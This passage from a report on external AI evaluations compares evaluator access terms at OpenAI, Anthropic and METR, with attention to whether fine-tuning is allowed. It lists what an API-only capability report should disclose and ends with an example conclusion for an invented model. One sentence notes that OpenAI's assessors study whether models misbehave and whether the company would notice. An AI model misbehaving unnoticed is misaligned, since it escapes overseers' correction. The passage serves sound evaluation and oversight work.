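None of the terms in the table mentions fine-tuning. METR can choose its own "elicitation experiments", which might include fine-tuning, but OpenAI describes METR's access to the checkpoints as sampling, which suggests that METR works through prompts. Apollo's tools and computing could also allow fine-tuning. At Anthropic, METR might be able to fine-tune models or read their activations if the risk teams' tools allow it, but the terms Anthropic has described cover equipment, tools and information without settling whether METR can do either.

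Neither programme has so far estimated an access gap, such as how much fine-tuning would add to GPT-6 Astra's hacking score. OpenAI's assessors mainly study whether models misbehave and whether the company would notice, while METR's published work at Anthropic concerns the pace of research.

### What an API-only report should state

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. For outside evaluations, the AI Evaluator Forum already has a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions. Transluce plans to use AEF-1 to document its working conditions at OpenAI, and to list the access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Testers who have only API access can report the same information.

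The report should give readers enough detail to repeat the test and to judge how far the score might rise:

- **The system.** Model name and snapshot, test dates, reasoning effort, tools, scaffold, and whether the provider's safety filters were on.
- **The access.** What the tester could do, what they asked for, and what the provider refused.
- **The search.** Every method the tester tried, with the number of rollouts, the cost and the hours of work, and whether the score was still rising when the search stopped.
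- **The results.** Successes and attempts for each task, refusals counted separately, and a final score on questions that played no part in the search, with its margin of error.
- **The threat.** Who might use the model, and whether they could fine-tune it or steal it.
- **The allowance.** Any access gap that the tester assumed, the models it came from, and the size of gap that would change the conclusion.
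- **The expiry.** A date or event, such as a new scaffold or fine-tuning service, after which someone should repeat the test.

Dates matter because the provider may have changed a system by the time a report on it appears. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, for example, include time to fix findings before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

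For the invented example, the conclusion of such a report might read:

> Through the public API, with safety filters on, our best set-up completed 38% of 262 new exercises. We are 95% confident that the model can complete at least 33% of exercises like these. For customers who can only send prompts, we estimate that this set-up completes no more than 43%. We cannot rule out that someone able to train the model could reach 50%. That would take a gain of 7 points over 43%, and training added up to 14 points on three comparable open models. We will repeat the test in three months, or sooner if the provider offers fine-tuning or a better scaffold becomes available.
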